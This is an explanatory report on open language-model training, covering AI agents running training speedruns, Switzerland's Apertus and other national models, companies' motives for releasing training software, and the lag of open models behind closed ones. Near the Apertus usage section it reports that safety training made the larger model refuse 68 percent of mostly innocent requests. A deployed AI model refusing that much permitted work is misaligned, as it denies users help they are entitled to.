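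These checks need a correct result to compare against. Argonne's test would not have caught the seed fault in SmolLM3, because the fault was already in the code and would have produced the same slightly bad result each time. Hugging Face found it by asking whether a model of this size should be doing better, which requires knowing roughly how training normally progresses.

The records therefore support a weaker claim than the one Collins made about lasers. A competent group can train a small model largely from public code and documents. For a run on hundreds or thousands of GPUs, experience still saves weeks, and all four teams above either had people who had done such a run before or got advice from others who had. But that help may have been convenient rather than necessary, and none of the records shows how a team with only the documents would have done.

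### AI agents as operators

AI agents may make human experience less important. They can read every public logbook, monitor a training run day and night, and test repairs on spare GPUs. The 2026 speedruns give some evidence of how well they do this. For example, one agent found a silent fault that the human contestants had missed for months.

But Prime Intellect's agents needed frequent help from its staff, and weaker models often attributed a crash to an idea when their own code had caused it. An operator who makes this mistake on a large run might discard a good recipe or replace healthy machines. The best models reran experiments with doubtful results before drawing conclusions, much as Hugging Face did when it trained the same small model with and without tensor parallelism.

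Speedruns are also much easier to operate than large runs, because each attempt is short and a single number shows whether it worked. An agent running SmolLM3 would have had to suspect a problem after two days despite a smooth loss curve, spend compute on a comparison to find the cause, and decide to discard 1 trillion tokens of training. It would have had few chances to learn from a wrong decision. The speedrun experiments did not test this kind of judgement, and the automatic recovery at Argonne and Marin does not involve it.

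## What have national model projects built with open software?

Governments and public research centres have used the same free software to build models for their own countries. Switzerland's Apertus is one of the best documented. Two technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released the first version in September 2025.

Governments have several reasons to want a national model. Commercial models often handle smaller languages badly. Public bodies may have to show that a model complies with local law, including rules about its training data. Training models also gives a country engineers who understand them.

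Control over supply became a more urgent reason for national model projects in June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

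### Three routes

A project can train a model from scratch, continue the pretraining of an existing open model, or do only post-training. The Swiss figures give a rough price for each, at the $3 per GPU-hour used earlier for an H100:

| Route | Compute for a 70-billion-parameter model | Cost | What the project decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Over 6 million GPU-hours | $18 million | Data, tokenizer, design and all later training |
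| Continued pretraining | 1.5 million GPU-hours for 2 trillion tokens | $4.5 million | Added data and all later training |
| Post-training only | About 60,000 GPU-hours for fine-tuning | $0.2 million | How the model behaves as an assistant |

The second figure comes from Apertus 1.5, which continued training from the first Apertus, but starting from a foreign model of the same size should cost about the same. The third is an estimate based on the amount of training data. Apertus 1.5 was fine-tuned on 155 billion tokens, about 1 percent of the 15 trillion used in the original pretraining, so the fine-tuning should have needed about 1 percent of the compute. Reinforcement learning, experiments and salaries would add to these costs.

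A public centre needs about as much chip time as a company to train a model from scratch. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a decision framework for governments, puts the training of Meta's Llama 3 70B at 6.4 million GPU-hours. A Korean team has trained a much larger model, A.X-K1, with 519 billion parameters.

*CHERRY* (2026), a report on another Korean project, says that adapting a foreign model is the fastest way to get a strong Korean one, but the result depends on another provider's weights, tokenizer and release schedule. A multilingual tokenizer also makes every request in Korean more expensive. CHERRY's developers therefore designed their own network and recipe, but their model still uses a multilingual vocabulary of 248,000 tokens, which they describe as "not yet sovereign" and are working to replace.

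*Thomson* (2026) defends building on existing open models, arguing that a country's independence now depends on its technical skill because the returns from large-scale pretraining are flattening. Its developers have applied parts of their training process to several base models, so they can change supplier, but they still need somebody to keep releasing good weights.

The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes using post-training alone to add Welsh to a model that officially supported seven other languages. The team used LoRA, a low-cost fine-tuning method, and replayed older kinds of training material to keep the model from forgetting what it knew. They chose a base model with public training data because they expected public institutions to want to audit it.

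### Training on a shared supercomputer

CSCS trained Apertus on Alps, a national supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips. The larger model has 70 billion parameters and the smaller one 8 billion. By the rule in the first section, pretraining the larger one took

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is two and a half times as much as Marin's 535-billion-parameter model used and about an eightieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The run used up to 4,096 chips and lasted about three months.

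The team worked from a fork, or modified copy, of Nvidia's Megatron-LM. They added a different optimizer and a new activation function, the formula each layer applies to its intermediate results. In tests on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, their design and training choices together improved efficiency by 30 to 40 percent. But the new function did not work with PyTorch's compiler in some software versions, and training could not start. CSCS engineers wrote their own GPU code for it, then made that code about 20 percent faster.

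Alps also runs climate models, weather forecasts and other research. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, report that converting the text into tokens put so much load on the shared storage that other users temporarily had less access to it. Checking websites' crawling rules sent requests out of the centre so quickly that internet providers' systems wrongly flagged them as an attack. If the providers had blocked the centre's addresses, unrelated research projects would have lost access to outside services.

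Sharing a machine also slowed the training of Apertus 1.5. For about two weeks, another project needed the whole machine, so the Apertus team could train only at night and at weekends. Scheduling and failures split the three main stages of the 70-billion-parameter run into 101 pieces. Restarts, checkpoints and stalls reduced the run's effective speed by about 30 percent.

In return, the team had access to one of Europe's largest research computers and to staff who knew it well. CSCS can also reassign machines between groups of users by changing the machines' labels in software, and it temporarily gave Apertus more machines to meet release deadlines.

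### Rules for the data

In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe stricter rules for training data than those of most open projects. Many websites have a robots.txt file that lists pages crawlers should not visit. The team checked these files for the largest English and non-English sites as they stood in January 2025. If a site blocked AI crawlers by then, the team deleted its pages from every crawl since 2013, removing about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of those in other languages.

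The opt-out rule only protects owners who object. When the team could not find a site's robots.txt file, it kept the site's pages. For version 1.5, the team considered a stricter rule for one large collection of web pages with images. This rule would have kept only pages from sites whose robots.txt files were on record, discarding 96 percent of the collection. The opt-out rule removed about 2 percent.

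The training method also makes it harder for the model to memorise text. The software trains the model to predict only about 98 percent of tokens, chosen at random, so the model is never trained to reproduce a long passage in full. In tests, this largely prevented word-for-word recall, even of passages that appeared 128 times during training.

The team designed these measures to satisfy the data provisions of the EU's AI Act, but does not claim that they are legally sufficient.

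### Version 1.5

Apertus 1.5 also accepts images and sound and has an optional reasoning mode. Swiss IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5* reported its release on 29 July 2026, while the post about the model on the project's own website, Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*, is dated 14 October.

*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, a technical report by Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), openly describes the team's mistakes. The team threw away its first attempt at the 8-billion-parameter model. The learning rate was too high, and the training text lacked the best English web pages, mathematics and code because the files were scattered across staff members' personal folders and the launch program missed some of them. Later, the supercomputer's automatic clean-up deleted part of the prepared data, which the team had to generate again.

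The 70-billion-parameter model received only half the planned training because the team wanted the chips for the next Apertus. Partly for this reason, it is barely better than the 8-billion-parameter model at understanding images and sound.

For reinforcement learning, the team used a fork of verl, ByteDance's framework, and about 349,000 tasks, most of which had answers that a program could check. The smaller model made about a million attempts. Running verl well on the Alps supercomputer required changes, including new software to send updated weights quickly across the network. This stage raised the two models' scores on IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, by 5.6 and 7.3 points.

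The team left out tasks that use tools, such as calling an outside program, because the tool servers were too slow. The finished models cannot reason and call tools in the same reply. Xu and colleagues say they did not design this release as an agent.

### Results

Xu and colleagues tested Apertus against other fully open models, including two from other public efforts, the European project EuroLLM and K2-V2 from the United Arab Emirates. The last three models in the table are open-weight models from American and Chinese companies. All figures are percentages, measured with reasoning modes switched off.

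| Model | Parameters | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (MATH) | Knowledge in many languages (Global-MMLU) | Questions about Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | 70 billion | 70.1 | 27.8 | 62.9 | 67.3 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 70 billion | 76.5 | 52.9 | 66.5 | 69.8 |
| EuroLLM | 22 billion | 69.0 | 38.0 | 58.2 | 66.3 |
| K2-V2 | 70 billion | 88.1 | 72.4 | 77.7 | 71.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 32 billion | 80.1 | 65.3 | 65.0 | 61.4 |
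| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 87.6 | 59.9 | 77.7 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 billion | 89.5 | 74.9 | 83.0 | 74.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 90.5 | 78.7 | 84.7 | 77.8 |

Apertus improved a great deal in a year, but it trails the companies' models on every benchmark in this table, including questions about Switzerland. Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 score higher with fewer than half the parameters. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus compares better. It scored 87.1 on IFEval, against 84.3 for the similar-sized Qwen3.5-9B, but it trails Qwen by 13 points on MMLU and 30 on MATH.

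Data rules do not explain the whole gap, because OLMo 3.1 is also fully open and beats Apertus in English and mathematics. Xu and colleagues think the learning rate for the original 70-billion-parameter run was too low. In addition, about 40 percent of the first model's training text was in languages other than English, which left less room for English.

K2-V2 shows that a fully open model from outside the United States and China can match Llama 3.3 on several tests. But it scored only 31.1 on IFEval, which looks oddly low beside its other scores, perhaps because the test settings did not suit it.

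### Languages

The first Apertus models were pretrained on text in 1,811 languages and post-trained on text in 149. Nobody has measured how well they handle most of the rarer languages.

The clearest success is in Romansh, a Swiss language with several written varieties. Bilingual reviewers, drawn from the authors and their professional contacts, rated translations without knowing which model had produced them. On translation from German into Sursilvan, one of those varieties, the small Apertus 1.5 scored 77 out of 100, compared with 52 for its predecessor and 3.5 for EuroLLM. In an automatic comparison, it also beat the much larger Gemma 4 in every Romansh variety tested.

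Much of this improvement came from post-training, which included about 76,000 examples in or about Romansh. A project that collected the same examples and trained a foreign model on them might have achieved much of the same improvement for far less money, though the original pretraining may have made the examples more effective.

Updating a model can also make it worse at a language. On an automatic test that compares characters, the smaller model's score for translating English into Serbian in Cyrillic script fell from 54.9 to 8.2. A drop that large suggests that the model had started answering in the Latin alphabet. Its score for Filipino fell from 60.2 to 47.5.

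EuroLLM concentrates on European languages and often translates them better than the small Apertus, which has about a third as many parameters. Reviewers gave EuroLLM 85 for English to Dutch and Apertus 74. EuroLLM can do very badly with languages from outside Europe. On the automatic test, it scored 10 and 11 for Swahili, while Apertus scored over 44.

### What stays foreign

Supporters call these models "sovereign", but companies also use the word to sell products. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out that Nvidia puts the label "sovereign-ai" on multilingual models that it has fine-tuned itself. Even Apertus, which Swiss institutions trained from scratch, depends heavily on foreign inputs:

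| Input | What Apertus 1.5 uses | What happens if the supplier stops |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and network | Nvidia GH200s and HPE's interconnect | Installed machines keep working, but repairs and upgrades become difficult |
| Frameworks | Forks of Megatron-LM and verl | The Swiss copies still work, but the team must maintain them alone |
| Text | Mostly public web collections from American and European groups | Existing copies remain, but the text gradually becomes dated |
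| Teacher models | Kimi, Qwen and MiniMax from China, Gemma from Google | Downloaded weights remain, but newer teachers may be unavailable |

The hardware is the weakest point, because CSCS needed its suppliers' help as well as their products. HPE corrected a fault in its network software during the first training campaign, and one Nvidia employee and three HPE employees helped write the engineering report.

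The teacher models, which generated worked solutions for training Apertus, have a less visible influence. Unlike the first version, Apertus 1.5 produces responses that sometimes name another company as its creator, especially in less common languages. The team found no such statements in its post-training data. It suspects the cause is text from other models on the web or a subtler trace in the worked solutions.

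The Apertus team relied partly on a Chinese model, Qwen, even to train Apertus on the project's own values. The team wrote a public charter for how Apertus should behave. In the final training stage for the smaller model, it used a version of Qwen to suggest improvements to each answer based on the charter, then trained Apertus to answer as if it had received those suggestions. This stage took two hours on 128 chips.

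The team could have avoided this dependence by having Apertus criticise its own answers. Apertus followed the charter better this way, with a win rate of 73 percent instead of 67, but its mathematics scores fell by about 3 percent, so the team chose Qwen.

### Is a national model worth the money?

Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most countries can build models at the frontier. They cite research finding that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind such systems. They think small and middle powers can realistically run models on their own machines and control the data that goes into them. They recommend combining this with negotiated guarantees of access, pooled regional projects, training for specialists, ordinary cyber security and open-weight models as a reserve.

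Their doubts about cost apply much less to a model like Apertus. Its largest training run cost an estimated $18 million, less than 4 percent of Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. But a model at that price cannot replace the ones that disappeared in June. Woodward and Rogoyski worry mainly about defending networks against skilled attackers, and Apertus is too weak for that work.

A downloaded open-weight model would be a better reserve, because no government can switch it off and a country does not need to have trained it. But the strongest such models come from China, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that relying on them carries more political risk than people usually assume. These models are also large. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte per parameter its weights take up 1,400 GB, which exceeds the memory of two eight-GPU H100 servers. A country would need public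 computers to run such a model for its government, even if it never pretrained one.

The argument for modest models is based on their use in ordinary public services. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers questions about public services. Its developers compared it with a commercial chatbot that a national agency already offered, and concluded that other agencies and countries could afford to do the same.

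*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an agency first define the task and ask whether it needs AI at all, then choose the smallest model that can do the job. It rejects both copying American and Chinese programmes and simply putting a local interface on foreign AI. Under this framework, a country might need several small models more than one large one, and post-training could supply many of them.

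A country can more easily justify pretraining from scratch if it wants legal control over the data, or engineers who could keep developing models if foreign companies stopped releasing weights. Apertus has given Switzerland both, but not a better assistant than the ones it could download.

### Who uses Apertus?

Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that Apertus had passed four million downloads by September 2026. Download counts are a poor measure of regular use because one organisation may download the same files many times. Ibrahim also reports that the model has found real uses, but that weaknesses on important tasks make it less competitive.

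In March, the project's earlier website, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, reported that Ticino, Switzerland's Italian-speaking canton, uses a fine-tuned Apertus for in-house translation. Translation suits what the model does best, and the canton can keep its documents on its own computers.

Apertus reached the general public only in September, a year after its original release, when the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its assistant, Lumo. Anchisi (2026) writes in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* that this gave the researchers their first direct feedback from real-world use.

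Those users are likely to notice two faults that Xu and colleagues measured. The larger model gave false answers to 60 percent of a set of short factual questions, slightly more than its predecessor. Safety training also made it refuse 68 percent of a difficult set of mostly innocent requests that resemble harmful ones, up from 3 percent before reinforcement learning and preference training.

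## Why do companies and institutes release training software?

The Swiss team trained Apertus with software that Nvidia and ByteDance had paid their own engineers to write. Other teams can count on such software only if its makers keep gaining something from giving it away. Some makers have stated what they gain, while for others, outsiders have inferred it from how the company earns money.

### Free software can sell chips

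Two goods are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one becomes cheaper, people buy more of the other, so a company that sells one can profit by giving the other away.

Suppose five teams want to train the 7-billion-parameter example model, which needs about $174,000 of GPU time. The finished model is worth $180,000 to one team and $200,000, $220,000, $250,000 and $300,000 to the others. All five go ahead if the training framework is free, but only two do if it costs $50,000, which raises the total to $224,000.

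| | Framework costs $50,000 | Framework is free |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that train a model | 2 | 5 |
| Spending on GPU time | $348,000 | $870,000 |
| Spending on the framework | $100,000 | $0 |
| Profit for a company that sells both and keeps half the GPU spending | $274,000 | $435,000 |

In this example, a company that sold only software would lose $100,000 by giving it away, while one that also sold GPU time would gain $161,000. The gain shrinks if some teams buy their GPU time elsewhere. The company has to supply at least 38 percent of the GPU time to gain from giving the software away, so the strategy suits a dominant chip maker best.

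Better software can also reduce demand for chips. If it halved the GPU time per model, ten teams would each have to train a model to keep total spending at $870,000. Investors have worried about cheap, efficient models for a similar reason. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) reports that Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July helped set off a fall in the shares of Nvidia and other chip companies.

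### Nvidia and Nemotron

Nemotron is Nvidia's family of open models, along with the datasets, recipes and software used to make them. Bryan Catanzaro, one of three vice-presidents leading the work, gave two reasons for it in a January 2026 Interconnects interview, *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*.

One reason is chip design. Nvidia has to decide which calculations its chips should speed up, and its customers cannot tell it everything they know because their experiments are expensive and secret. Nvidia therefore trains large models itself. For example, it pretrained the bigger Nemotron 3 models mostly with 4-bit numbers because its Blackwell chips process these very quickly.

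The other reason is market growth. Catanzaro expects Nvidia to have more opportunities to sell its systems as more people build AI, and he calls Nemotron "a business decision" rather than charity.

Chip design explains why Nvidia trains models but only partly explains why it publishes them. Catanzaro argues in ByteByteGo's *How NVIDIA Builds Open Models for the Age of AI* that a company can easily fool itself about a model it keeps private. But Nvidia could avoid that problem by releasing only the weights. Market growth better explains why it also releases datasets and recipes, which help other teams train their own models and so use more chips.

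Nvidia had a more immediate reason to start Megatron-LM. According to Catanzaro, some companies claimed in 2017 that transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, could not be made with Nvidia's hardware. He wanted to prove them wrong and gave little thought to whether outsiders would find the code easy to use. Four Nvidia teams now share the work on Megatron-LM.

Journalists have inferred other motives. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* describes Nemotron as a response to Chinese open models and a way to keep developers on Nvidia's hardware. Gizmodo's *Nvidia wants to be your open source model provider* suggests that Huang is worried about those models while China is also developing rival chips. Catanzaro denies that Nvidia is trying to prevent competition. Whatever the intention, software tuned for one company's chips makes it harder to switch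 to another's. But AMD has adapted Megatron-LM to its own chips, so the code does not tie users to Nvidia completely.

About 500 people work almost full-time on Nemotron. The Decoder also reports that Nvidia will spend $26 billion on open models over five years, but that figure is probably too high. *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models* says the company's filings give this amount for cloud computing agreements, which cover research in general and a service that Nvidia sells.

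Nvidia also uses Nemotron to reach governments and companies that want their own AI. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) presents the models as a base that organisations can adapt with local data and run on machines they control. Many of those machines will need Nvidia's chips. *KI-Agenten auf Speed* (Hintze) reports that the next generation, Nemotron 4, is due in early 2027.

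### AMD and Google

AMD sells far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and buyers may doubt that they can train a large model on AMD's chips. In September 2026 AMD released Instella-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes training the model from scratch on AMD chips with 7.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, pretraining took about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1.4 times as much as the 7-billion-parameter example.

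AMD's stated aim is transparent research, and consistent with that, it published checkpoints from every major stage, the training code, the settings and the data mixtures. In AMD's own tests, the finished model averaged 73.2, slightly ahead of Ai2's 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model at 72.0. AMD probably also wanted to advertise its chips, since in its report it invites others to reproduce and extend the work "on AMD platforms". Customers can start from settings that have already worked on this hardware. But the model is too small to show how AMD's chips would perform in training a frontier model.

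AMD did most of the training in Primus, its own open framework, which runs on top of Nvidia's Megatron-LM. Nvidia's free software therefore helped AMD, a competitor, demonstrate its chips. Nvidia may consider this drawback small compared with the extra demand that releasing the code creates for its own products.

Google has used Ai2's work in a similar way. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google engineers repeated Ai2's run on TPUs to test MaxText, Google's open training framework. They chose Olmo 3 partly because its public logs gave them an independent GPU run to compare with. The TPUs reached up to 57.4 percent utilisation, compared with the 43 percent Ai2 reported on H100s. The two chips have different top speeds, so these figures do not show which is faster or cheaper. But Google rents out TPUs, and reproducing a well-known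 GPU run on them is a good way to attract customers.

### Meta and PyTorch

Meta earns most of its money from advertising, but it also develops PyTorch and gives it away. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told shareholders that PyTorch's popularity had "been very valuable for us", because Meta can more easily use outside research written with it. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024) also quotes Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, as saying of the company's open models that "openness isn't altruism".

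Meta gave up formal control of PyTorch in September 2022, when it donated the project to a new foundation under the non-profit Linux Foundation. Osborne studied 43 AI projects that companies had donated in this way and received answers from the maintainers of 16. All 16 considered it important to attract outside contributors, 14 wanted wider adoption, and 10 wanted to influence industry standards. None of PyTorch's maintainers answered, and Osborne was a contractor for the Linux Foundation at the time.

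Several respondents from other projects guessed that Meta wanted to make PyTorch the standard and end TensorFlow, Google's competing library. One called the donation "a death knell to TensorFlow". However, Google has a seat on the foundation's board.

A company can also release a free version of something its rivals sell, so that they can no longer charge much for it. This motive cannot explain the release of PyTorch, because TensorFlow was already free. It is more plausible for Meta's Llama models, which competed with models that other companies sold as a service. In its public explanations, Meta stresses better products and faster innovation and does not mention this motive.

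Osborne cites a study by Yue and Nagle that found no net rise in activity on PyTorch after the donation. Meta contributed much less, app developers and cloud companies contributed about the same, and chip makers contributed more. Some of the work therefore moved from Meta to chip makers, whose products are worth more when PyTorch runs well on them.

Meta has become less open since then. It stopped developing torchtune, and Liu and colleagues list Meta's 2026 model Muse Spark as closed. PyTorch is better protected against such changes because many other companies need it.

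### DeepSeek and Hugging Face

In February 2025 DeepSeek released parts of its infrastructure over a week. They included DeepEP, which sends tokens between experts on different GPUs; DeepGEMM, which multiplies matrices of 8-bit numbers; and a file system for feeding data to large clusters. DeepSeek sells access to its models but not chips, so it would not benefit from extra demand for GPUs.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, explained the company's openness in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He called it more a cultural choice than a commercial one and said that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work, which helps a company attract talent. The releases built DeepSeek's reputation among engineers. AMD copied DeepSeek-V3's expert design and used its tokenizer in Instella-MoE. Outsiders cannot easily measure how many people DeepSeek recruited as a result, but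 some of Osborne's interviewees at other companies also linked open projects to hiring.

Hugging Face runs the Hub, a website where people share models and datasets, and sells subscriptions and computing to some of its users. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024) notes that Hugging Face's free libraries let people download models from the Hub, change them and share the results there. The libraries probably bring users to the Hub, which may be why the company releases them, but this is inferred from its business, and the company has not said so. This explanation fits TRL, which anyone can use to adapt a model, better than Nanotron, which is useful mainly to the few teams that pretrain models. Nanotron probably helps Hugging Face's own research and reputation more than it attracts users.

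### Public-interest science

Ai2, EleutherAI and Open Athena are non-profits and do not need the software to sell anything.

Ai2 says it shares its models, data and code so that others can investigate the same scientific questions. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's post-training, argues in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that the recipes are research infrastructure, because outside researchers can use them to answer far more questions than Ai2's own staff could.

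Non-profits often lack the staff to support users of their code. In the Catanzaro interview, Lambert said he was glad that Ai2's code was not more popular, since its researchers would have had to answer all the questions. Nvidia, by contrast, has engineers whose job is to help its customers succeed.

### What developers hold back

| Input | Who withholds it | Who releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Most developers of open-weight models, wholly or partly | Nvidia, Ai2 |
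| Tasks and graders for reinforcement learning | Start-ups that buy private collections from brokers | Nvidia, and Ai2 with DR Tulu 2 |
| Newest versions | Start-ups that publish a weaker version of their private framework | Ai2, which released Olmo-core 3 while still pretraining the model it was built for |
| Cluster tools | DeepSeek | Argonne, which published its start-up program |

Companies tend to withhold whatever would help a competitor make the product they sell. A start-up that sells a model has good reason to keep its data and graders private. Nvidia can release both because, according to Catanzaro, its business depends on systems rather than on a model. It still takes a legal risk by publishing pretraining data.

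Some code stays private because releasing it would be too much work. In April 2025 DeepSeek explained that its inference engine depended on internal tools for managing its cluster and had diverged greatly from the public project it was based on. DeepSeek did not have enough staff to maintain a public version, so it offered to release separate parts instead.

### The departures from Ai2

Ali Farhadi resigned as Ai2's chief executive in March 2026. Bill Hilf, the board's chair, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models and that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The board had to consider whether trying to keep up with technology companies was the best use of donations.

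Farhadi soon joined Microsoft, as did Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led the OLMo project. By May, GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo team. One was Luca Soldaini, whose advice Marin had used during its troubled 32-billion-parameter run. Lambert, who left separately, wrote that fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind as ever and falling further behind.

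A change in funding may have contributed to the departures. Ai2's main funder is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created on the instructions of Ai2's late founder, Paul Allen. People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that the fund was replacing Ai2's annual budget with grants for specific proposals and would probably favour practical uses of AI over open foundation models. The fund replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that it was still developing its strategy. Ai2 described the losses as "a small number of departures", said its mission had not changed, and pointed to a new computing cluster, part of the project that the NSF and Nvidia are funding.

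Ai2 has kept releasing software and models since then. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) announced a framework designed to train mixture-of-experts models with up to about a trillion parameters. The next Olmo was in pretraining by October. Its design draws on Olmo Hybrid, an experimental model that matched Olmo 3 7B on MMLU with 49 percent fewer training tokens. Ai2 made four open releases in one week, starting with Olmicro on 30 November and ending with Molmo 3, a family of models for understanding images and three-dimensional space (Wiggers, 2026, *Molmo 3*).

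Ai2 is also doing more applied work. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model* (Bishop, 2026) reports a gift of about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, for an open climate model. Ai2's job advertisement *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology* is for a researcher to adapt models such as OLMo to data from brain cells. Ai2 plans to release the code for both projects, so applied work can still be open, but neither project involves pretraining a new general-purpose language model.

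Ai2 kept releasing work after losing most of a leading team, though some of those releases probably draw on work that began before the departures. The next Olmo will be a better test of whether the remaining staff can complete a large model and publish everything needed to reproduce it.

### Depending on a few sponsors

Open software often depends on a few companies. Osborne cites research showing that about 10 percent of the companies involved in OpenStack, a large cloud-computing project, made 80 percent of the code changes. Users worry about this. Clients of the consultancy behind Kedro, one of the donated projects, asked what would happen if its team disappeared.

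The risk to a framework is manageable if many companies need it, because some of them will probably keep it working. PyTorch has this protection, but OLMo-core has much less because Ai2 does most of the work on it and few companies would lose money if Ai2 stopped.

New models and datasets are more vulnerable, because each large run needs new funding. Nvidia is providing about half the money for Ai2's NSF project, and Nvidia's datasets supply much of the text for other open models. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive paid for the GPUs used in Marin's largest run. Nvidia has a commercial reason to continue, which may make its support more reliable than that of a charity, whose priorities can change. But that reason would weaken if open models stopped increasing demand for its chips, and no other sponsor of open training has given as much.

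## How far behind the leading labs are open training projects?

Fully open models such as OLMo trail the best open-weight models, which in turn trail the best closed models. Claims that open AI has nearly caught up usually concern only open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) makes such a claim, but it also reports that none of 16 notable open releases came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI.

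In December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models the public could use. Fully open models were much further behind.

### Snowball and its open-weight rivals

Feuer estimates from a set of benchmarks that Snowball trails similar-sized open-weight models by nine to fifteen months. The Marin team ranked Snowball and its peers on each benchmark and averaged the ranks, so a lower number is better. Snowball averaged 8.13, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS averaged 8.93. A gap of less than 4.14 is not statistically significant, so these benchmarks don't show which of the two is better. Snowball came out almost fifteen months after GPT-OSS, which matches the upper end of Feuer's range.

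The team also adjusted the ranks for training compute. Snowball then came first with 5.18, against 8.29 for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, but its lead over the runner-up was not significant. Feuer calls the science behind this comparison immature. If the result holds up, Snowball trails mainly because Marin had less compute, and its recipe is about as good as its rivals'.

Marin's 535-billion-parameter model, which used about twenty times Snowball's compute, could narrow the gap after post-training.

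### Open-weight and closed models

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a model-testing company, and counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached that score. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, was at 368.

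The lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so any such figure depends on the date it is measured. It also depends on the country. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Raschka's figures show no steady trend since 2024. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Ergo 175. In June 2026, Dborin extrapolated the shrinking gap on one index and half-seriously predicted, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, that it would reach zero on that date. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days that day. Dborin had also averaged 18 benchmarks, on which the lag had stayed just under five months, and this average proved a better predictor than the single index.

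Most other estimates of the lag are longer than Raschka's. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, and Barry used a version limited to cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla fitted a trend to METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public benchmarks with results on eight with private questions.

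| Estimate | Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Progress Index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

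The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that public scores make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers cannot train on questions they have never seen. The lag may also be longer because the private tests cover skills at which these models are weaker.

All these estimates leave out models that laboratories have not released. As Raschka notes, a laboratory may have reached a given score privately long before the public could use the model. Ben Cottier estimated in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, that OpenAI delayed publishing its GPT-3 paper by four months and that DeepMind delayed its paper on Gopher, a rival model, by nine. A four-month delay today would more than double Raschka's figure. But open-weight developers also finish models before they publish them, so the true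 lag is longer only by the difference between the two delays.

### Why the lags do not add up

Snowball is probably further behind the closed frontier than the 12 to 18 months you get by adding Feuer's and Raschka's estimates. Feuer put Snowball nine to fifteen months behind open-weight models of similar size, and Raschka put the best open-weight model of any size three months behind the closed frontier. Neither estimate includes the lag between small open-weight models and the large ones, which can be more than forty times their size. The two also used different tests.

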